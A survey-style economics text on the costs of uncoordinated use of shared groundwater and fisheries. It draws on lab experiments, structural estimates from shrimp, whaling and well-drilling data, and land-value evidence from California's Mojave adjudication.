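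In the shared bathtub, where the damage from pumping spread evenly, most subjects behaved myopically. When they bore more of the damage themselves, they were less myopic, and average pumping lay between the planner's solution and the feedback equilibrium. Subjects with their own aquifer were the least myopic, though they still pumped somewhat more than was best for them. Many who looked myopic in the shared bathtub may therefore have understood the future cost but given it little weight because most of it fell on others.

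Djiguemde estimates social efficiency in the experiment at 80 percent, compared with 50 to 80 percent if every subject had been myopic. Subjects who used an aquifer alone reached about 95 percent. By these figures, sharing the aquifer reduced efficiency roughly three times as much as poor planning did.

In a follow-up by Liu, Suter and colleagues (2014), *Strategic entry and externalities in groundwater resources*, subjects decided whether to invest in a well before choosing how much to pump. Both decisions depended significantly on how the damage spread between wells. A study that fixes the number of wells in advance leaves out the effect on investment.

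### One user or two

Gardner and colleagues had no single-user control, so they could not measure how much of the loss came from optimisation errors. A much larger experiment in Montpellier included this control. In *Continuous versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments*, Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues (2022) gave 200 students a stock each and had another 190 share stocks in pairs.

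The stock started at 15 units and received a constant recharge. Extraction became cheaper as the stock rose and cost nothing above 20 units. A planner would let the stock grow to 20. Two users in a feedback equilibrium would reduce it to 6.6, and two myopic users would almost empty it. Subjects played for ten minutes, and their pay included what they would earn if they continued forever at their final extraction rate. Some subjects could change their extraction rate every second, which approximates continuous time, and others only every ten seconds.

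The table compares average earnings with predictions calculated from the published parameters. All figures are percentages of the maximum.

| Users and timing | If myopic | In feedback equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 31% | 100% | 88% |
| Two users, a decision every ten seconds | 17% | 48% | 48% |
| Two users, a decision every second | 17% | 48% | 64% |

Djiguemde and colleagues classed only 37 percent of lone users as following the optimal rule, but they classed only five of the 200 as myopic. Lone users lost just 12 percent on average, because small departures from the best plan do little harm. If similar errors account for 12 percentage points of the pairs' loss, competition accounts for the other 40 points with slow decisions and 24 with fast ones. This split is approximate, because one player's mistake can provoke a reaction from the other.

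The exact match between slow pairs and the feedback equilibrium is partly a coincidence, because only six of those 46 pairs followed the feedback rule. Another 14 were myopic, two cooperated fully and 24 fitted none of these patterns. Among the 49 fast pairs, six followed the feedback rule, three were myopic, one cooperated fully and 39 fitted none.

Nineteen of the unclassified pairs kept the stock near its starting level. This takes no calculation beyond matching extraction to recharge, and it earns the two players 82 percent of the maximum if they extract equal amounts. Rules of thumb also did well in *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, where pairs extracted in continuous time. Play settled at several stock levels, and simple rules led to levels similar to those in the best equilibrium. That experiment excluded people who could not hold a stock steady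 in a preliminary test, so its subjects were better than average at the task.

Faster decisions made no difference to lone users, so they must have changed how the pairs interacted. Djiguemde and colleagues suggest that a player in continuous time can signal with little loss of payoff, by cutting extraction for a second or two to see whether the partner follows, or by raising it briefly in retaliation. With ten-second periods, a signal has to last the full ten seconds, so the loss is five to ten times as large. The fast pairs did extract more steadily, and the two partners' rates were closer together, but the experiment could not prove that signalling was the reason. Farmers who choose their crops once a year are probably more like the slow pairs.

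The classifications depend heavily on the method. Herr and colleagues assigned each subject to the nearest predicted path, so even a subject who followed none of the paths received a label. Djiguemde and colleagues therefore also required a subject's extraction to rise and fall with the prediction. They criticise the test that Suter and colleagues used because it can classify a subject as myopic when very erratic choices make the estimate too imprecise to rule out myopia.

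### Current stock or past behaviour

In theory, users who remember one another's behaviour can sustain the planner's solution by threatening to punish overuse. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Vespa (2020) tested whether they do so in a game where such threats can support full efficiency. Cooperation proved difficult, and even when it would have paid very well, the most common behaviour was consistent with equilibrium rules that depend only on the current stock. This behaviour became less common as the rewards for cooperation grew.

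Subjects in simpler games were more willing to respond to past play. In *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) started from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each gain by cheating but do better if both cooperate. They then added a state that the players' choices could change. According to an earlier version of the study, when subjects' choices strongly affected each other both immediately and through the state, most subjects reached the efficient outcome by responding to past play. Subjects more often responded only to the state if either effect was missing or if the game had more possible states.

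An aquifer can have many different water levels, which makes it more like the games where subjects based their choices on the current state. They may have done so partly because a partner's restraint is harder to recognise when the appropriate amount of extraction keeps changing. Vespa also suggests that a changing game leaves players less sure of what others will do, which may push them away from efficient play. These findings give some support for using the feedback equilibrium as a modelling benchmark, at least when users cannot talk to each other.

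Communication can change the result considerably. Djiguemde's survey describes an experiment by Janssen and colleagues in which groups harvested tokens from a grid that regrew at a rate that depended on how many remained. Groups that could communicate harvested less and let the resource recover. Groups that could fine one another but not communicate did not earn more. In most of the other experiments, subjects could not communicate. Farmers who share an aquifer can talk at any time, so these experiments may understate how well a small community would manage.

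### Random supplies and the limits of the laboratory

Few experiments have combined a shared, lasting stock with a random supply. Gardner and colleagues used a stock with no recharge, and the Montpellier stock received the same amount throughout. *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas*, by Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, comes closer, using a stochastic game with a limited number of rounds. The players' joint decisions determine when the game ends, so overuse can end it early.

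In their earlier version, Vespa and Wilson also added small random disturbances to one game, but this did not make subjects rely more on the current state. The result is only weak evidence about aquifers, where a dry year can be a large shock. The Montpellier screens also showed each pair's total extraction, so players could work out what their partner was taking. Farmers without meters cannot work this out, so they may mistake a dry year for cheating.

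Uncertainty can also affect how people manage a resource alone. In a fishery experiment by Hey and colleagues, which Djiguemde reviews, each of 121 subjects managed a separate fish stock. Those who saw only an inaccurate count of the fish tended to alternate between fishing and waiting. Among those who also knew nothing about how the stock grew, about 90 percent caught too little. In a shared fishery, catching too little by mistake would partly offset the overfishing caused by competition, so a confused group could look cooperative. A single-user control is therefore useful even when groups seem to do well.

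In the experiment by Suter and colleagues, each game had a 15 percent chance of ending after every period, so games lasted fewer than seven periods on average. For a risk-neutral player, this is equivalent to a discount rate of about 18 percent per period, which gives much less reason to save than the 5 percent a year used in many basin models. The experimental groups of two to ten users are also tiny compared with the number of users in most farming regions.

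Most of the subjects were students who had never managed a well and had little money at stake. But experience does not guarantee cooperation. Noussair and colleagues (2015) ran a field experiment in which groups of four recreational fishers shared a limited allowable catch, and found no evidence that the fishers cooperated.

The efficiency figures do not estimate the loss in a real basin, because experimenters choose parameters that keep the predictions far apart. Otherwise they could not tell which prediction a subject's behavior matched. The parameters of Gisser and Sánchez's Pecos Basin would work poorly in an experiment, because subjects who played the myopic and planned solutions would earn almost exactly the same.

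## Estimates from the observed choices of real users

Outside the laboratory, researchers can record what fishers and farmers do, but they have to infer the payoffs. In structural estimation, economists assume that users are playing an equilibrium, usually a feedback equilibrium. They look for the costs and benefits that would make the recorded choices best for the users, then compute what a planner with the same costs and benefits would do.

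### From choices to payoffs

Take a skipper who decides each morning whether to fish. Let *v*<sub>1</sub> be the value of going out and *v*<sub>0</sub> the value of staying in port, both including expected later income. Things that only the skipper knows about, such as a sore back or a family wedding, also affect the decision. In the usual model of these hidden influences, called the logit, the probability *P* of going out satisfies

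ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = (*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>)/*σ*,

where *σ* measures how strong the hidden influences are.

Suppose the skipper goes out on half of the days when the expected catch is worth $300, and on 73 percent of otherwise identical days when it is worth $500. At $300 the left side is zero, so a trip must cost the skipper $300 in total. At $500 the left side is about 1, so *σ* is about $200.

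The $300 includes fuel and the skipper's time, plus any later income lost because shrimp caught today cannot grow. To separate the two, the researcher first uses the records to estimate how likely each user is to go out in each situation, and how the situation changes from day to day with the weather, prices and the stock. The researcher then guesses the payoffs, simulates everyone's future behaviour with the estimated probabilities, and adds up what the skipper could expect to earn after going out or staying in. The researcher revises the guess until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. This works only if the skipper correctly predicts how the others will behave and responds as well as possible, which is the equilibrium assumption.

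The last step is to solve the planner's problem with the estimated payoffs and compare the result with what the users obtained. When a game has several equilibria, records are more useful than a simulation because they reflect the equilibrium that users actually played, provided they all kept to the same one. But nobody has observed the planner's solution, so its estimated value depends on the researcher's formulas for catches, costs and growth, which are often applied well outside the range of the data.

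### Shrimp boats in North Carolina

Huang and Smith (2014), in *The dynamic efficiency costs of common-pool resource exploitation*, used this method to study an open-access shrimp fishery. They had six years of state records on every vessel that went out, including when it fished, what it caught, the price of the catch and the equipment on board. They added daily weather, weekly fuel prices and fishery closures, all of which affect whether a skipper goes out.

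Nobody counts the shrimp in the water, so the model treats the stock as a hidden variable. Yun (2025) points out in *Navigating the Commons* that Huang and Smith also assume that fishers affect one another only through the total number of vessels, and that the set of fishers does not change.

Shrimp grow during the season, and larger ones sell for more. But a skipper who leaves small shrimp in the water has to share them with the whole fleet later. Huang and Smith found that fishers respond to one another by fishing more than is optimal early in the season. The planner in their study controls how many vessels may fish at each point in the season.

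Smith told Duke Today (2014) that profits could rise by up to 49 percent on average "under perfect conditions", and that in some cases more efficient practices raised annual revenue by 20 percent. A 49 percent gain means the fishers were earning about a third less than they could have. Closing the fishery for part of the year, the traditional remedy, increased revenue by only 2 percent, according to UConn Today's *Fisheries Management Study Casts Aside Conventional Wisdom*.

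An early version of the study, Huang's thesis *Three Essays on Analyses of Marine Resources Management with Micro-data* (2009), put the loss at 17.4 percent of annual revenue, or 31.4 percent of the fishery's rent before the cost of capital. Another early version, *Measuring the Dynamic Efficiency Costs of Common Property Resource Exploitation* (Huang 2009), attributed 31 percent of the loss to a smaller harvest and 69 percent to the cost of excess fishing effort.

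This division helps explain why the loss is much larger than the 0.004 percent that Gisser and Sánchez found in the Pecos Basin. Water that farms pump too early still grows crops, whereas much of the extra fishing burns fuel to catch shrimp that another boat would have caught. The damage also occurs within the same season, so discounting barely reduces it.

When many boats are out at once, congestion reduces each boat's catch and profit that day. The lower profits discourage some skippers from fishing, so more shrimp survive to reach a larger size. Huang and Smith conclude that congestion is costly at the time but beneficial in the long run, because it partly offsets the excess fishing. A measure that only relieved congestion could therefore do harm by making early trips more attractive.

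Annual catch limits for individual fishers may not solve the problem either. Smith and Huang warn that such limits sometimes cause a race to fish early in the season. An annual limit does not stop fishers from catching small shrimp in the first weeks. The quotas in the groundwater experiment by Gardner and colleagues had a similar weakness, because subjects still raced for the cheapest tokens.

### Entry and investment

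Assuming a fixed set of fishers is reasonable over six years, but less so over several decades. Yun studies American whaling from 1804 to 1909, when no regulator limited the catch and firms could enter or leave the industry and buy or sell ships. In the late 1840s, about 750 of the world's roughly 900 whaling ships were American.

Yun estimates that a 1 percent increase in the number of whales raised a firm's catch by 5.2 percent. The whale stock fell by 14 percent between 1820 and 1850, which would have reduced the catch from the same ships and crews by 54 percent. Total ship capacity grew by 545 percent over the same period, and the resulting congestion reduced each firm's catch by another 11 percent. Only part of these productivity losses is deadweight loss, because a planner would have hunted whales too.

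A tax on each whale could correct the damage to the stock, but Yun finds that too many ships would remain in the industry. The best policy adds a fixed charge that depends on a firm's capacity and productivity. A model that takes the number of users as given cannot account for these excess ships.

With many firms, a full feedback equilibrium is too complicated to compute, because each firm's best choice depends on the situation of every other firm. Yun instead assumes that each firm bases its choices on its own situation and a few totals, such as the fleet's capacity and catch. The same simplification has made it possible to estimate groundwater games. Sears and colleagues earlier simulated two neighbouring plots in California, and later estimated users' payoffs from recorded choices. *Groundwater Under Open Access* (Sears, Lin Lawell and Walter, 2020) models extraction without assigned rights,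 and *Property Rights and Groundwater Management* (Sears, Lin Lawell and colleagues, 2021) examines property rights in California. A later version of their Californian model replaces the full list of other users' situations with summary statistics.

### Drilling wells in southern India

The Californian models concern how much users pump from wells they already have. *Over-Drilling* (Bueren, Giné and colleagues, 2025) studies the decision to drill a well in two drought-prone districts of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, where farmers get free electricity for seven to nine hours a day.

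The hard rock there stores little water. The monsoon refills it, and farmers use most of that water in the following dry season. Water tables across the undivided state of Andhra Pradesh showed practically no trend between 1998 and 2014, so pumping has little effect on later years. The main externality is interference between nearby wells, which reduce each other's flow and make each other more likely to fail.

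Bueren and colleagues used a survey of 2,862 plots. Farmers made 526 attempts to drill wells on these plots between 2012 and 2016, and 197 succeeded. A failed attempt costs about 28,800 rupees and a successful one about 59,800, so a working well costs nearly 108,000 rupees on average once failures are included.

They first estimated how the number of nearby wells affects a well's flow and its chance of failing. They then searched for payoffs that reproduce the drilling rates on plots of different sizes, with and without an existing well. Farmers in the model consider only the wells on their own and adjoining plots, and their expectations about their neighbours are correct on average. This is much simpler than tracking every well in a village, since the average village map has 881 plots.

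Drilling choices do not reliably reveal how much farmers discount the future, so Bueren and colleagues used land values instead. They chose a discount factor of 0.95 because it best matched the difference in land value between plots where farmers had drilled and plots where they had not.

The table compares free electricity with an annual charge of 8,500 rupees per working well, which covers the cost of the power. The money amounts are present values in thousands of rupees per acre of land with groundwater potential.

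| | Free electricity | Charge that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Working wells per acre in the long run | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Value to farmers | 54.7 | 24.6 |
| Cost of the subsidy | 38.9 | 0 |
| Net value to society | 15.8 | 24.6 |

Free electricity thus causes a loss of 8,800 rupees ($135) per acre, or 23 percent of the subsidy's cost. To find out how much of this loss comes from interference, Bueren and colleagues simulated villages where wells have no effect on one another. They lowered farm productivity in these villages to keep the number of wells under free electricity the same. The loss fell to 4,700 rupees, so interference accounts for nearly half of the original loss.

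Farmers drill without coordination under both policies, so the $135 does not measure the gap between competing users and a planner. The best uniform charge, which also accounts for interference, is 10,500 rupees a year. Compared with charging farmers only for their electricity, it reduces the number of wells only slightly and adds little to welfare. A planner who could choose the site of every well might do better.

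Charging for power would be unpopular because the owner of a plot with one working well would lose about 147,000 rupees. Bueren and colleagues suggest paying farmers 130,000 rupees upfront for each existing connection. The government would still save about 23 percent of what it spends on the subsidy.

The estimate leaves out any excess pumping from existing wells. Bueren and colleagues expect this excess to be small, citing Ryan and Sudarshan's finding that electricity rationing in Rajasthan kept average pumping close to the social optimum. They also assume the number of wells has settled at its long-run level, so their method may not suit northwest India, where water tables are falling.

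### Irrigation in Nebraska

*Optimal and Sustainable Groundwater Use* estimates the gain from taxing groundwater in the part of the Ogallala aquifer under Nebraska. Farmers in its model choose crops and water use to maximise their current profit, so they are myopic and do not play a strategic game.

The data come from federal surveys in 2008, 2013 and 2018, which recorded how much water each farmer put on each crop and the resulting yield. A crop-growth model estimates how much a little more water would raise the yield. A farmer who maximises profit irrigates until the value of that extra yield equals the cost of the extra water, so the cost can be inferred from the recorded water use. This cost averages $137 per acre-foot but varies widely between farms. A 10 percent increase in it reduces water use by only about 3 percent.

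A tax of about $13 per acre-foot maximises farmers' expected profits, counting the tax revenue. It raises the present value of profits by 0.13 percent on average and by about 1 percent in some counties, though in others the best tax is zero. Stopping the aquifer's decline would require a tax of $170 per acre-foot, which would cut profits by 20 percent.

These results come from a hundred simulated centuries of weather, drawn from the years 1984 to 2018. They suggest that the Gisser–Sánchez effect can hold with random weather and payoffs estimated from farmers' own choices. The gain of 0.13 percent is about thirty times that in the Pecos Basin, but still tiny.

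The gain might be smaller still. The preferred estimate, which compares counties, is that each extra foot of depth adds $5.43 to the cost of an acre-foot of water. A comparison of individual farms gives only 25 cents, about the same as Gisser and Sánchez's figure of 3.5 cents in 1968 dollars after conversion to 2018 prices. Counties with deeper water may have higher costs for other reasons, and if so, the larger estimate exaggerates the damage from a falling water table.

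Other assumptions could cause the model to understate the loss. It treats each county as a separate bathtub, so it leaves out the stronger effect that wells have on close neighbours. It also assumes that farmers cannot drill more wells or buy more efficient equipment.

Inferring costs from choices can overstate them, because any unexplained restraint counts as evidence of a high cost. In the 2013 survey, the estimated cost of water was exceptionally high. That year was unusually dry, and some farmers probably wanted more water than their wells could deliver. The study therefore excludes the 2013 cost estimates from its later calculations.

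### Whether users respond to one another

To test for strategic behaviour without estimating a whole game, a researcher can check whether users change their extraction when their neighbours do. Simply comparing neighbours' extraction would be misleading, because neighbours have similar soil and weather and influence each other.

Pfeiffer and Lin (2009), in *Groundwater Pumping and Spatial Externalities in Agriculture*, dealt with this problem in western Kansas. They had pumping records from 1996 to 2005 for about 8,000 wells and other extraction points each year. Each farmer has a permit for a maximum annual amount, and regulators issued about three quarters of the permits between 1963 and 1981. A neighbour's permit strongly affects how much that neighbour pumps, but should have no direct effect on anyone else's pumping. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore used only the part of the neighbours' pumping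 that the neighbours' permits predict, with weights that reflect distance and the way water moves through the aquifer.

When neighbours pump an extra 1,000 acre-feet, the water table falls by about 1.5 feet and a farmer pumps about 10 acre-feet more. The average well pumps 136 acre-feet a year, so the response is modest. Pfeiffer and Lin estimate that about 2 percent of the region's extraction is excessive because of these effects between neighbours.

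With the straight-line demand of the Pecos model, pumping 2 percent too much would reduce farmers' net benefit by only about 0.04 percent. But farmers may also ignore the costs they impose on neighbours whose pumping never changes, and a study of responses would probably miss that part of the loss.

Farmers in southern India respond in the opposite direction, as an extra working well on a neighbouring plot makes a farmer less likely to drill in the survey data that Bueren and colleagues used. The two results are compatible. A new well is a costly investment that interference makes less profitable, whereas a farmer who already has a well can use it to take water before the neighbours do.

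Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz (2025), in *Climate Maladaptation and the Commons*, test whether the strength of the externality changes how farmers respond to a subsidy. In their model, each farmer ignores a share *θ* of the effect that pumping has on the future water table. For ten equal farms over a bathtub aquifer, *θ* would be 0.9. More efficient irrigation makes water more productive now and more valuable to save. If *θ* is high, farmers respond mainly to the gain in current productivity, because they would keep little of the water they saved.

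The test uses a $1.35 billion Indian programme that began in March 2020 and mainly subsidises micro-irrigation, which delivers water close to plant roots. It covers 227 subdistricts in seven states. Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz gave each subdistrict an externality score, which is higher where water flows easily through the rock and where more farming households live close together. They compared the programme's effect in subdistricts above and below the median score.

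Overall, the programme had no detectable effect on extraction, but extraction fell by 9.2 percent where the externality was weak and rose by 11.0 percent where it was strong. Where the externality was strong, farmers also grew more than one crop a year on an additional 2.4 percent of the land, a fifth more than before. The decrease in extraction is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the evidence for the increase is much stronger.

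The programme also affected how well groundwater protected farmers against drought. Where the externality was weak, farmers pumped less in normal years and more in dry ones; where it was strong, the reverse was true. This is some of the most direct field evidence that a commons problem can reduce a stock's buffer value, an effect that Zhang and Sato's simulations did not reliably show.

However, water that flows easily through rock also flows easily into a well. Farmers in high-scoring areas may have expanded irrigation partly because their wells could supply it, even if they paid no attention to their neighbours. A planner might also use more water once it became more productive, so the 11 percent increase may not all be waste. Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz do not estimate how much welfare farmers lose compared with what they would have under a planner.

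### Testing the equilibrium assumption

The main weakness of structural estimates is the assumption of equilibrium play. If users make mistakes, follow habits or cooperate, the method attributes the resulting behavior to their payoffs. In the experiment by Gardner and colleagues, for example, some subjects ordered as if tokens were free. An economist who saw only those orders and assumed equilibrium would conclude that the subjects valued tokens more than they did. The estimated loss would then leave out much of the damage from their mistakes. Fishers who held back out of consideration for others would instead appear to have high costs.

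In *Non-Parametric Tests of the Tragedy of the Commons*, Banzhaf, Liu and colleagues (2019) propose a test of equilibrium behaviour, which they point out Huang and Smith assume without testing. The test requires no particular formula for catches or costs. It applies to a game without a lasting stock, where each user's share of total revenue equals their share of total effort.

In equilibrium, each user's marginal cost is below the average revenue per unit of effort by an amount proportional to that user's share of the total effort. A user's marginal cost also must not fall as their effort increases. If no set of costs satisfies both conditions, the users were not playing this equilibrium.

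One of their examples has two users, with effort expressed here in boat-days and revenue in thousands of dollars. In a good year, the first user fishes for 70 days and the second for 60, and together they earn $350,000, or $2,692 per boat-day. The first user's marginal cost cannot be negative, so revenue per boat-day exceeds it by at most $2,692. For the second user, this difference must be six sevenths as large, or at most $2,308, so the second user's marginal cost is at least $385. In a bad year, the two fish for 50 and 100 days and earn $50,000, or $333 per boat-day. The second user's marginal cost must now be below $333 even though this user is fishing much more, so marginal costs that never fall with effort cannot explain both years.

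Banzhaf and colleagues applied the test, along with versions that allow for errors in the data, to Norway's coastal fishery for cod and other whitefish. They found evidence against the model. In 2003, Norway introduced individual fishing rights for large vessels but not for small ones. Afterwards the test rejected the model more often for the large vessels, as we would expect if fishing rights reduce the incentive to race. The behaviour of the small vessels may have moved closer to what the model predicts.

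The Norwegian test does not show that Huang and Smith's estimates are wrong. It concerns a game in which fishers look only at the current period, and it assumes that each fisher's costs stay the same over time. A fisher who looks ahead also considers the user cost, which changes with the stock. Such a fisher could fail the test while playing a feedback equilibrium perfectly.

Researchers can also test an estimated model by checking whether it predicts behaviour they did not use to fit it. Bueren and colleagues fitted their model to drilling rates by plot size and number of existing wells, without using farmers' responses to their neighbours. The model predicts that one more working well nearby lowers the chance of drilling in a given year by 3.6 percentage points. The survey estimate is close, at 4.4 points, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.8 points. The farmers'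 real response could therefore be much weaker or stronger than the model predicts.

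## Places where pumping was brought under control

Some groups of users have limited their pumping, and land prices and well records show the effects. In California, the strictest form of control is adjudication, a court settlement that caps total pumping and gives each user a share. An adjudicated basin still falls short of the planner's solution, so its results show how much of the possible gain a real institution can achieve.

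### A boundary across the Mojave aquifer

The Mojave Desert, northeast of Los Angeles, gets less than two inches of rain a year, yet farmers grow alfalfa and pistachios there with water from one of California's largest aquifers. Between 1964 and 1990 the water table fell by 30 feet. A first attempt to divide the water failed in the 1970s. A lawsuit in 1990 began a second attempt, most users accepted limits in 1993, and the court confirmed the settlement in 1996. Each user received a permanent right to a share of the permitted pumping, based on their use between 1986 and 1990. The permitted total shrinks over time. Users may lease or sell their rights to farms or towns in the same part of the basin.

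The settlement applies only where the territory of the Mojave Water Agency overlaps the drainage area of the Mojave River, which leaves out part of the aquifer. The agency's borders follow old survey lines and the drainage area follows ridges on the surface, so neither closely matches the extent of the water below. Farms just outside the boundary pump from the same aquifer without any limit.

*Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access* (Ayres, Meng and Plantinga, 2019) used this boundary to estimate the settlement's value. Local assessors must include water rights in the value of farmland, so a parcel's assessed value reflects both the limit on its pumping and the chance to sell its rights. Among 3,060 parcels within 2.8 kilometres of the boundary, land inside was worth 219 percent more than land outside. Land outside averaged about $12,100 a parcel, so the difference was about $26,500.

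This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 23 to 918 percent. Land values did not jump at false boundaries drawn three, six and nine kilometres away, which suggests that the real boundary matters. But land inside the real boundary was already worth about 53 percent more in the late 1970s, a gap that could be due to chance. If that gap had nothing to do with water rights, the settlement only doubled land values. If buyers in the 1970s already expected a settlement, the true effect is more than a doubling.

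The assessments may also be unreliable. The average parcel inside the boundary held permanent water rights worth $195,000, far more than the gain in land value. Ayres, Meng and Plantinga treat this as a reassuring upper limit on the gain, since owners gave up free pumping in return for their rights. However, an owner who could sell the rights alone for $195,000 would not sell the land and the rights together for less. Either a few parcels hold most of the rights or the assessors undervalued the parcels.

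### Why the estimate is a lower bound

If the settlement slows the fall of the water table, unrestricted farms next door also pump from a higher table, since water seeps outwards. A comparison across the boundary misses this benefit because both sides share it.

Suppose that without the settlement, a falling water table would have reduced the value of outside land from $12,100 to $10,000. Land inside would then have been worth $10,000 too, instead of about $38,600. The true gain would be $28,600, but the comparison would still give $26,500. The water table is higher still farther inside the boundary, so the gain there should be at least as large if the land is otherwise similar.

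The argument depends on the settlement having raised the water table, and there is fairly good evidence that it did. The water table's decline slowed most sharply around 1993, when the first limits took effect, although the agency had also begun importing water in 1990. After 1993, people drilled more wells just outside the boundary than just inside. Ayres, Meng and Plantinga attribute this to water seeping outwards, but the limits would also have discouraged drilling inside. The price of pumping rights is more convincing evidence, because nobody would pay for permission to pump unless the limit restricted their pumping.

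The boundary comparison leaves out the higher water table, so it captures only two effects of the settlement, the limit on pumping and the right to trade. Because the limit lowers land values, the positive result must come from trade. The estimated increase in land value is nearly 500 percent near the growing towns in the south and about 45 percent in the north, where it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most permanent sales (77 percent) were between farms.

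Ayres, Meng and Plantinga estimate that trade accounts for at most 39 percent of the total benefit, which includes the benefit of a higher water table. The confidence interval runs from −24 to 128 percent, so the true share is very uncertain.

Applying the northern and southern estimates to all the farmland inside the boundary gives a gain of $350 million in 2015 dollars. Ayres, Meng and Plantinga describe this as a 40 percent increase, but the two estimates are 45 percent and nearly 500 percent, so their average cannot be 40 percent. The 40 percent is probably the gain as a share of the land's current value. If so, the land is worth about two thirds more than it would be without the settlement. Towns gained a further $72–131 million after paying for the rights they bought, because the old law had given them lower priority than farms.

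### What land prices and models leave out

The Mojave estimate compares free pumping with an actual settlement instead of a perfect plan, and the settlement has several flaws. Its target water level may not be the best one, and users can carry unused rights forward for only one year. A perfect plan for the same users would do at least as well, so the settlement's gain is a minimum estimate of the loss from free pumping.

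Land prices reflect things that modellers usually leave out, such as annual fees, the effort of complying with the rules and the risk that a court will change those rules. They also reflect buyers' own forecasts, so the researcher does not have to choose a demand curve or a discount rate. But if buyers misjudge the future, the estimate will be wrong. Land prices exclude money already spent on lawyers and any benefit to people who own no land in the sample. A model can include those people, separate one externality from another and calculate how much better the best plan would be.

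The Mojave gain looks so large beside the few percent in most basin simulations partly because those simulations usually include only farms. In the Mojave, towns that valued water highly could not buy it from farmers who valued it less until the settlement allowed it. Part of the gain therefore comes from moving water to higher-valued uses, which would have been worthwhile even if total pumping had been right from the start.

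Limits on pumping do not raise land values everywhere. *Groundwater regulation impacts on Nebraska land values* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2025) reports that pumping quotas in Nebraska left land values unchanged. Bans on new wells reduced the value of unirrigated land by 9 percent, presumably because its owners lost the option to irrigate. The bans had no significant effect on the value of irrigated land, so buyers paid no detectable premium for protection from new competitors.

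### Fixed quotas in wet and dry years

A cap can stop a water table from falling but still distribute pumping badly between years, because a fixed quota permits the same amount every year, whereas the planner usually pumps more when rivers are low.

*Essays on Economics of Groundwater Resource Management* (Zhao 2019) compares several arrangements in a two-period model. Users can buy surface water, which costs more in a drought, or pump groundwater, which costs more as the water table falls. The table shows how much more groundwater each user pumps in the first period when the price of surface water rises by one dollar, assuming many users and a binding quota.

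| Arrangement | Extra pumping per user |
|---|---|
| Planner | 0.67 |
| Free pumping | 0.50 |
| Quota, with unused rights carried forward | 0.33 |
| Quota, without carry-over | 0 |

Free users respond less than the planner because they have too little reason to save water in wet years. Users with a quota respond even less, since any extra water they pump today uses up rights they will need later. Zhao also considers a quota that rises and falls with each year's recharge. Without carry-over, this quota does worse than a constant one because it allows the most pumping in wet years, when rivers are full and groundwater is least needed.

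A separate example shows how large the loss from this rigidity can be. Each of ten users earns *zq* − *q*²/2 from pumping *q* units, where *z* is higher in a dry year. Every unit has a user cost of 4, of which the user who pumps it bears 0.4. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and the regulator sets the quota at 6, the planner's average.

| *z* in a wet or dry year | Planned pumping | Free pumping | Average yearly loss, free pumping | Average yearly loss, quota of 6 |
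|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 12 | 4 or 8 | 7.6 or 11.6 | 6.48 | 2.00 |
| 6 or 14 | 2 or 10 | 5.6 or 13.6 | 6.48 | 7.24 |

When conditions vary moderately between wet and dry years, the quota removes about two thirds of the loss. When they vary widely, it does more harm than free pumping. It leaves crops short in dry years and doesn't restrain anyone in wet years, because users then want only 5.6 units. If users could bank unused rights without limit, they would do best to pump 2 units in a wet year and 10 in a dry one, as the planner would. A charge of 3.6 per unit would have the same effect. Banking limited to one year, as in the Mojave, gives much less protection against a multi-year drought.

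Zhao tests the theory with 87 wells in 33 southern Californian basins from 2000 to 2015. Over four years, the water level rose by an average of 0.7 feet in court-settled basins and fell by 7.5 feet in the others. After adjusting for rainfall and for changes in population and farmland, the difference was 14 feet.

Zhao compared three dry periods with two wet ones to see how pumping responded to drought. Relative to wet periods, water levels in dry periods held up about 8 to 9 feet better in court-settled basins than elsewhere. Zhao concludes that users in the court-settled basins increased their pumping less when surface water was scarce.

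The evidence on water levels is stronger than the evidence on rigidity, because Zhao observed levels rather than pumping. The two groups of basins also differ greatly in farmland, which covers about 4 percent of the court-settled basins in the sample and 48 percent of the others. Crops need more irrigation in a drought, so farming areas would probably pump more in dry years under any rules. Marcheva (2025), in *The benefits and costs of agricultural adaptation to surface water scarcity*, finds that Californian farmers respond to low river forecasts more by pumping groundwater than by saving water.

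Zhao's results on carry-over are also weak. The drought difference is 2.7 feet in settled basins that allow carry-over and 4.5 feet in those that do not, which is the expected order. But the combined estimate is well above both numbers, when it should normally lie between them. Neither separate estimate is statistically significant once Zhao adjusts for conditions common to all basins in each period.

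### From a gross gain to a net one

Planning was worth $0.79 million to the first section's ten farms, before any costs. Suppose lawyers and hydrologists for a settlement cost $0.5 million, and reading the meters costs $10,000 a year, or $0.2 million in present value. The farms then net $0.09 million. If the settlement achieves only 80 percent of the possible gain, as private shares of the stock did in Provencher and Burt's simulation, the farms lose about $0.07 million by coordinating.

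The Mojave settlement cost about $40 million to set up, and its estimated gain for farms and towns together is $422–481 million. If these estimates are right, the net gain is at least $382 million, before subtracting the cost of any earlier efforts to reach agreement. Other basins have less to gain. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap (2018) report in *How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action* that litigation in some basins has probably cost more than $11 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is over a hundred times the total gain from planning that Gisser and Sánchez found in the Pecos Basin.

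Most Californian basins had no firm limits on pumping when Ayres, Edwards and Libecap examined them. Of 445 basins, 309 had no pumping controls and 105 had management plans that generally did not restrict individual wells. Only 31 had defined rights to groundwater.

In their model, users adopt controls if the total gain is at least as large as the cost of reaching agreement. That cost rises with the differences between users' individual gains. For example, if ten farms would each gain $1 million, all have reason to agree. If five would gain $4 million and five would lose $2 million, the total is still $10 million, but half the farms have reason to fight the plan in court. Zhao describes a similar conflict over time, in which farmers above the deepest part of an aquifer may delay regulation because they will have more water once others run out.

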